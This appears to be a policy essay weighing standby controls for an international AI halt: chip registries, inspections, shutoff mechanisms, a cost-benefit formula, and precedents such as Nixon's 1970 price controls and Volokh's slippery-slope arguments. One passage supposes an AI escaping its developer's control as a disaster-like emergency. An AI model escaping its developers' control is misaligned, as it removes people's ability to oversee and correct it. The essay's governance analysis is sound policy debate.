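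A complete shutdown is much easier to verify than a milder halt, and MIRI says visits to count chips and install cameras could start "almost immediately" with current technology. An unprepared government could therefore verify a complete shutdown long before it could verify a milder halt.

Some preparations take almost no effort if governments make them early. *Verification for International AI Governance* advises against putting AI chips in the same place as secret military equipment. An army that already keeps them together will probably refuse inspectors during a crisis. Moving thousands of chips elsewhere would take weeks or months, and there may not be enough time.

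Governments also need time to get used to foreign inspectors. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years and checked every truck that left (Uppsala University, 2026). Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The United States and China would probably be unable to arrange similar inspections at hundreds of data centers in a week.

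The 1963 test ban did not cover underground explosions, after the United States and the Soviet Union had failed to agree on inspections. Seismologists could not always distinguish a test from an earthquake, and on-site inspections would also have created an opportunity for spying. War on the Rocks points out that the number of inspections each side proposed was a political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept. An AI agreement negotiated in a hurry might similarly leave out military data centers.

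Under MIRI's gradual approach, the United States and China would also set up hotlines, exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems and data centers, and test methods for checking what chips are doing before committing to a full treaty. If they waited for a crisis, they would have to do all this at once, while each suspected the other of using the talks to catch up or pull ahead.

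### The case for waiting

A crisis could also remove many of the obstacles. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) observes that governments are unlikely to accept expensive inspections while AI security is a low priority, but that this may change as the risks become more pressing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites the Cuban Missile Crisis and the September 11 attacks as shocks that led even rivals to cooperate fairly quickly. An emergency would make courts and legislators more willing to accept broad powers.

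The essay *The Scramble: getting in position to pace the frontier* makes the most detailed case for improvising. It predicts that the decision will resemble the Cuban Missile Crisis, which lasted 13 days, more than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took three years to negotiate and two more to take effect. After two to four weeks of emergency talks, the United States and China would make a rough interim deal to gain about three months. They would check compliance with spies, satellites and inspectors while they built something better.

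On this view, much of today's research on verification is premature. Fewer than 100 people work full-time on monitoring frontier AI. The essay predicts a hundred to a thousand times as many after a crisis, and advanced AI might help them. Money would also be plentiful, judging by the roughly $4.6 trillion in relief that the US government provided during the COVID pandemic. A year of work by a few researchers now might therefore save only days of work after a crisis.

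The essay also estimates that if American developers stopped, China would need 10 to 14 months to catch up. If that is right, the United States could tolerate substantial Chinese cheating during a three-month deal without losing its lead. China would have more reason to worry about cheating, because an American developer that secretly kept going would get even further ahead.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments don't need new technology to enforce a slowdown. The US and China would place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies to read internal messages, code and records of computing jobs, and to question employees. This would reveal trade secrets, but the article argues that a rival government could probably steal most of them anyway. Inspectors with this much access could enforce much more precise rules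 than a complete halt, which weakens the argument that an unprepared halt has to be harsh.

But the plan would work only at companies the inspectors knew about. The article proposes finding hidden projects by comparing the chips at declared sites with chipmakers' records of production and sales. That comparison is much of the work of a registry, and the article doesn't explain how quickly officials could trace chips that distributors had resold.

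Waiting might also help governments choose a better threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements, four of which limited the size of a training run. The strictest limit, MIRI's, was 10²⁴ FLOP, and two others were a thousand times higher. A law passed now could easily set a number that looks foolish in three years. This is a better argument against early limits on training than against early registration of chips, because officials can apply a new threshold to an existing list. But they could not apply a lower threshold to clusters missing from the list, so a registry that starts at clusters of 10,000 chips might need expensive additions later.

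People could also learn to evade early rules. If a registry covered only clusters above 1,000 chips, some owners would build clusters of 900. MIRI itself warns that monitoring large data centers encourages cheaters to spread a training run across small ones. A government planning to cheat could spend years studying what inspectors look at, whereas a sudden search might catch it unprepared. Ordinary owners, however, probably have more incentive to report before a halt than during one. Reporting 200 chips to a registry that forbids nothing only means filling out a few forms, but once a halt is in force, owners who report their chips might lose the use of them.

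### What officials could improvise

In the first few days of a halt, officials could order the big cloud companies to stop training, send people to the best-known data centers, and demand sales records from chipmakers. They could also point satellites at suspected sites and ask the companies' employees to report violations. Baker and colleagues think that interviews, whistleblower programs and intelligence work need relatively little preparation. Monitoring devices and features built into chips could still be circumvented until researchers made substantial progress on them.

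Over the following months, a well-funded government could train inspectors, move small clusters into shared buildings and perhaps install the first monitoring devices. Other work would be harder to speed up. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends starting early on data centers that rival governments both trust and on chips that can run models but not train them. It estimates that one kind of secure monitoring processor could be ready to install on existing chips in less than two years. More money might shorten that, but engineers would still have to build the processor and let experts on both sides try to break it.

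Other losses would be permanent. No emergency law could recover sales records that a distributor had already destroyed, or produce past photographs of a building site that nobody was watching. Every month without a registry adds chips that officials would later have to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if governments tracked every new chip, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, at the start of an agreement, and that starting the tracking earlier would make this search smaller.

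Even *The Scramble* recommends some preparation before the crisis. It says the outcome would depend largely on "what already exists when it starts", and it calls for more work now on inspection procedures, satellite monitoring and tracing chips through the supply chain, but would postpone the elaborate hardware. A government that followed this advice would prepare much less than MIRI wants but would still begin to record where the chips are.

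## Whether standby controls are neutral or a step toward a pause

Supporters of early preparation usually call it neutral. They argue that a government gives up little now to keep a choice open, so people who disagree about a halt can still agree to prepare for one. Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) for this reason. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Ball wrote that he didn't know whether or when it would be necessary to slow AI down, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for doing so.

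Opponents suspect that a government able to halt AI development will end up doing so. Some people who want a pause today worry instead that politicians will build the controls and think they have dealt with the problem.

### What the option is worth

The ability to choose later is worth paying for if better information may arrive in the meantime and some mistakes are permanent. A government can lift a halt it regrets, but it can't recall a dangerous model that has already spread. Whether the option is worth its price depends on five numbers. Preparing pays if:

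p × B > C + q × M

Here *p* is the yearly chance that a halt is needed, *B* is the gain from being ready for it, *C* is the yearly cost of the controls, *q* is the yearly chance that someone misuses them, and *M* is the harm from that misuse.

Suppose the controls cost $1 billion a year and the chance of needing a halt is 2 percent a year. If nobody ever misuses them, *B* must exceed $50 billion:

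$1 billion ÷ 0.02 = $50 billion

If there is also a 2 percent yearly chance of a wrongful halt that does $100 billion of harm, the expected misuse costs $2 billion a year, twice as much as the controls themselves. *B* must then exceed $150 billion:

($1 billion + 0.02 × $100 billion) ÷ 0.02 = $150 billion

These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on *p*:

| Yearly chance that a halt is needed | *B* must exceed, with no misuse | *B* must exceed, with a 2% yearly chance of $100 billion in harm |
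|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $500 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| 2% | $50 billion | $150 billion |
| 10% | $10 billion | $30 billion |

A plain registry is much easier to justify. Registering and inspecting only the large American sites would cost at most about $318 million a year by the earlier estimate, so at *p* = 2 percent and with no misuse, *B* would have to exceed only $16 billion. Meeting IFP's condition that early steps should be useful even if the danger never appears would also lower *C*. If a registry prevented enough chip smuggling to pay for itself, it would be worth having at any *p*, as long as nobody misused it.

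*B* is smaller than it may look because it measures only how much more a prepared halt would achieve than an improvised one. It excludes whatever an unprepared government could achieve by calling five cloud companies.

People also disagree about how much harm a halt would do. Katja Grace, in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), considers the harm of too much regulation minuscule compared with the harm of too little. She thinks that if AI development stopped, it would be unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time, because people would not forget about something so valuable. IFP worries more about delayed cures. Even a temporary halt of three years could delay a cure until after some patients had died.

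The hardest number to estimate is *q*. Past uses of emergency powers offer a rough guide. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) classifies 115 of 853 declarations of emergency, or 13 percent, as unlawful. If 13 percent of halts were wrongful and justified ones came in 2 percent of years, wrongful ones would come in about 0.3 percent of years. With the same *M* and *C*, *B* would then have to exceed about $66 billion. But 13 percent is too high for a democracy, because autocracies broke their constitutions more often. It is also too low in that it counts only unlawful declarations, and a government could lawfully halt AI over a danger that turned out not to exist.

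Only the misuse that the controls add should count, because a frightened government could stop AI development for bad reasons without a registry, probably with cruder methods. IFP expects that if serious risks appear and nobody has prepared, the public will demand action and may get something like the recently proposed ban on AI data centers. If well-designed controls made such a ban less likely, *q* could be negative.

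### Why a cheaper halt is a likelier one

In the formula, *p* and *q* are fixed, but building the controls may change how often governments halt AI. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and an unprepared halt would cost $500 billion because officials would have to shut down whole data centers. A government that weighs only these costs should order the halt once the chance of catastrophe passes 5 percent. If preparation reduces the cost of the halt to $200 billion, the government should order it once the chance passes 2 percent.

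Standby controls are neutral in that they commit nobody to a halt, but they do make one more likely. This is not in itself a reason to oppose them, since it makes sense to use a remedy more often when it does less damage, but it is a reason for someone who expects the government to misjudge the danger.

*The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, by the law professor Volokh (2003), examines when a law that someone supports raises the chance of a later law they oppose, even if everybody can see the difference between the two. His main example is gun registration. Confiscating guns without a registry would mean searching every home, but with one, the police would only have to visit registered owners who hadn't handed in their guns, and the registry might also give them legal grounds for the search. Confiscation eventually followed registration in England, New York City and Australia, though Volokh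 says it is impossible to be sure that registration helped cause it.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope June*, a blog version of the article, gives an example about street cameras. Suppose 20 percent of voters want no cameras, 20 percent want cameras without face recognition, and 60 percent want cameras with it. Thirty percent of those who want either kind of camera vote no because of the cost. Plain cameras then win with 56 percent of the vote, while a system with face recognition would have received 42 percent. A few years later, with the cameras in place, adding face recognition costs almost nothing and 60 percent vote for it, so the voters who wanted only plain cameras have helped bring about what they opposed.

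A registry could lead to a halt in the same way, but the effect is probably weaker than with guns. Most of the work of confiscating guns is finding them. The main losses from halting AI would be the forgone progress and the idle chips, which a list of addresses doesn't reduce. Officials can also find the largest clusters without a registry. Monitoring equipment and tested shutdown procedures would make a halt much less disruptive, because hospitals and other customers could keep their services.

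Research on emergency powers gives some support to both sides. In *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018) found that when emergencies are easier to declare, governments declare more of them over natural disasters but not over political turmoil. An AI that escaped its developer's control might resemble a natural disaster, while a quarrel with China over training limits would be closer to turmoil. Prepared powers also often go unused. During the Covid pandemic, only half of the governments with constitutional provisions for a state of emergency used them to declare one, according to *State of Emergency* (2024), though some of the others may have managed with ordinary laws.

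### Nixon's standby price controls

In August 1970 the US Congress gave President Nixon the power to freeze prices, rents, wages and salaries. He hadn't asked for it. In *Statement on Signing Bill Extending the Defense Production Act*, Nixon (1970) called this part of the bill objectionable and repeated that he did not intend to use the power. He agreed with an earlier president's advisers that such controls were a last resort for an emergency like all-out war. He wrote that if Congress thought the economy needed controls, it should make them mandatory. The House had just voted 270 to 11 against doing that, though it was willing to give the president the option.

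The power to impose controls was supposed to last six months. In the Senate debate on the *Amendment of Defense Production Act of 1950*, one critic compared this limit to letting a fireman use the water supply for only 30 minutes during a three-alarm fire. When the law came up for renewal in early 1971, Treasury Secretary John Connally told Congress that Nixon was still uninterested in controls but would accept an extension, according to Financial History (2021). Congress extended it. On August 15, 1971, a year to the day after the original law took effect, Nixon ordered a 90-day freeze in *Executive Order 11615*.

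Nixon's ninety-day freeze on wages and prices began almost three years of controls. More flexible controls followed the freeze, and Nixon ordered a second freeze in June 1973. The authority for controls lapsed in April 1974. Nixon later said his proposals for the period after controls were not meant to leave the economy "under the shadow of standby controls".

Congress was also worried about inflation, so it might have passed controls in 1971 even without the earlier law. But because the law existed, Nixon could impose in a day the controls that the House had refused to order a year before. If officials promise that a chip shutoff is only for extreme emergencies, a skeptic can fairly point out that Nixon said the same about the controls and apparently meant it. The case also gives some support to Grace, because the controls ended.

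### How controls grow and change purpose

Volokh describes another way a mild rule can lead to a harsh one. In *Enforcement Need Slippery Slopes* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2022), he imagines a country that bans marijuana but enforces the ban lightly. Some people who would have preferred no ban may then support intrusive searches, because they dislike a law that everybody ignores. A chip registry could create similar pressure. If inspectors found 5 percent of chips missing, officials would have a good argument for searching warehouses, recording individual chips or lowering the threshold.

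Plan A already includes one such extension. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that training a frontier model on ordinary phones and computers would take 5 to 10 percent of all those in the world today, so the plan leaves these devices alone. But if production of consumer hardware were heading toward twice its current level, under the plan governments might have to cap it or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they can't train AI. Alexander stresses that nobody would need a license for a laptop. Still, either measure would extend rules written for data centers to consumer electronics, and better algorithms could make that happen sooner.

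Officials can also use the same tools for other purposes. They used an export-control power to take Claude Fable 5 off the market, although Congress had not written that power for recalling AI models. The chip rules of January 2026 were part of a plan to sell certain chips to China, yet Alexander considers them a substantial part of what Plan A would require. The rules include checks on customers and tests by an independent laboratory to confirm that each chip is no faster than its maker claims.

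Standby controls could even speed up a race to superintelligence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the research agenda in which MIRI's technical governance team proposes its off switch, compares a halt with a US National Project, in which the American government would race to build superintelligence and keep rivals from doing so. The agenda calls that project extremely dangerous but acknowledges that many measures would help with both, such as stopping AI technology from spreading and finding out what other countries can build. A president with a complete list of American chips could use it to stop training or to commandeer the chips for a government project.

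### How supporters and rivals present the controls

MIRI openly wants the off switch to lead to a halt. The summary of its agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describes building the infrastructure for restricting AI, "which leads into an internationally coordinated Halt". Elsewhere, the agenda argues that humanity's ability to stop AI development "should be uncontroversial", and that building it wouldn't require an immediate shutdown or agreement about the risks. These statements are compatible, since MIRI can hope to use the off switch and still be right that others should want it too. The agenda says there isn't enough political will for a halt at present, so MIRI's main request is to preserve the option.

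An opponent of a halt may therefore distrust even a modest proposal from MIRI. Volokh thinks it can be rational to oppose small steps by default when they come from a group known to want larger ones. But Senator Banks and the House Foreign Affairs Committee also want to track chips, and they aren't trying to stop AI. Distrust of a proposal's backers is a stronger argument against mutual killswitches, which hardly anybody proposes for any purpose other than halting AI.

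Events after the employees' letter give opponents some grounds for worry. The signers asked only for tools, but in August Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, describing the letter as a call for "a pause button" and demanding that they pause immediately. Common Dreams' *'Don't Wait, Regulate'* reports that in September he and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, and that Alex Sobel introduced a similar bill in Britain. The AI Futures Project also went further than the reversible first steps that Alexander had described in July. By December 1, Lifland (2026) was arguing on the project's behalf, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that AI research and development should pause as soon as possible.

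No government had built any of the requested tools by then, so the tools can't have caused these demands. The attack on Hugging Face and the incidents that followed are a more likely cause. At most, the letter made it more respectable to talk about stopping.

Foreign governments may be more suspicious than domestic opponents. In September, after several AI executives called for a slowdown, Beijing described the calls as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Amodei had given Beijing a reason for this reaction by writing in his essay that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world. China was reacting to talk of a slowdown, not to a registry, but it could see American standby controls the same way, especially alongside tighter export controls. It could then do as much AI training as possible before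 any agreement.

### The worry that preparation excuses delay

People who want a pause now worry that building a way to stop later will become an excuse for not stopping now. *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence*, from the newsletter Obsolete, calls a pause button "wholly inadequate". The button used to be the writer's main policy recommendation, but the writer now thinks its main appeal was that nobody could object to it. Nate Soares of MIRI made a milder complaint about the employees' letter. He welcomed it as progress but wanted it to ask for the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

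The AI companies' own promises are the best evidence for this worry. In his letter to them, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Sanders reminded them that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause if its models outgrew its safety procedures, and that Meta and OpenAI had made similar promises in 2025. He argued that AI had reached the critical point and that the companies were still racing ahead. That isn't quite fair to OpenAI, which had just applied its "critical" threshold to its new model, Astra, and locked the model down. But it still intended to release Astra soon and had no interest in a long pause. A company that promises to stop under certain conditions can continue until somebody decides that those conditions have been met, and the company usually makes that decision itself.

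The formula can account for this problem. If the government would use the controls in only half the cases that call for them, the expected benefit halves, and *B* must double to compensate. In the misuse example, *B* would have to exceed $300 billion instead of $150 billion. If preparing also weakened the pressure for an immediate pause that would have succeeded, that loss would count as a further cost.

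The size of that loss depends on whether a pause is politically possible now. The American and Chinese governments both refuse one, so building the controls probably doesn't displace much. People who support a registry can also still demand a pause. Geoffrey Irving, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that nobody at a frontier company should be working on more capable AI now, and that each company that stops makes it easier for others to stop. But he thinks industry coordination, federal laws and international treaties would be better still. He objects only to waiting for them, since they may take years.

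### Safeguards that would make the option more neutral

Each safeguard has a price, because anything that makes a wrongful halt harder tends to make a justified one harder too. Suppose a safeguard halves the chance of misuse in the earlier example, from 2 to 1 percent, but delays a justified halt so much that a fifth of *B* is lost. The break-even is then:

($1 billion + 0.01 × $100 billion) ÷ (0.02 × 0.8) = $125 billion

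That is better than $150 billion. If the delay cost more than a third of *B*, the safeguard would do more harm than good.

The six-month limit on Nixon's power forced Congress to vote again, but renewing a power is easy when the president says he won't use it. An expiry date would work better on the power to suspend training than on the registry, because if the registry lapsed and officials deleted it, they might never recover the records. Congress could keep the registry permanently and require a new vote every two years on the power to suspend training.

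Congress could restrict the registry to owners, addresses and chip counts, and forbid other agencies to use it. A later Congress could easily repeal that rule, so a technical limit is more reliable. In Volokh's example, the government could deliberately buy cameras that are incompatible with face recognition. The equivalent for chips is a location check with no remote shutoff, as in the Chip Security Act. Officials could add a shutoff later, but they would have to pay for it and defend it in public. Without one, a halt would depend on people going to the data centers.

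Volokh also argues that firm constitutional rights can make people more willing to accept small restrictions, because they know how far the restrictions can go. No such right protects AI training. A law that guaranteed compensation for unlawful suspensions would be a weaker substitute, and Congress could more easily change it.

In 1970 Congress authorized wage and price controls and left the president to decide whether to impose them. For AI chips, it could approve a registry and inspections now but require a second vote for any halt. Opponents of a halt could then support the registry without handing the later decision to a president they don't trust. However, a large site could finish a forbidden training run while Congress was still debating. A reasonable compromise would let the president stop training immediately, but the order would expire after two or three weeks unless Congress approved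 it.

Bjørnskov and colleagues found that emergency declarations were more likely to be unconstitutional in countries that required a second legislative chamber to approve them. This doesn't show that the vote causes abuse, because a government that has to meet more conditions has more chances to break one, and some governments may have skipped a vote they expected to lose. Still, requiring an extra vote doesn't by itself guarantee restraint. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, also found that more permissive emergency provisions were associated with a higher risk of unlawful behavior during the pandemic, which is a reason to define the grounds for a halt narrowly.

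The Volokh Conspiracy's *Reacting to the Possibility of Slippage* suggests pairing a new control with the relaxation of an old one, so that people who fear a slide toward more control get some loosening in return. Faster grid connections for registered sites would be one such concession. Supporters of an immediate pause would like this bargain least, because faster connections would lead to more chips.
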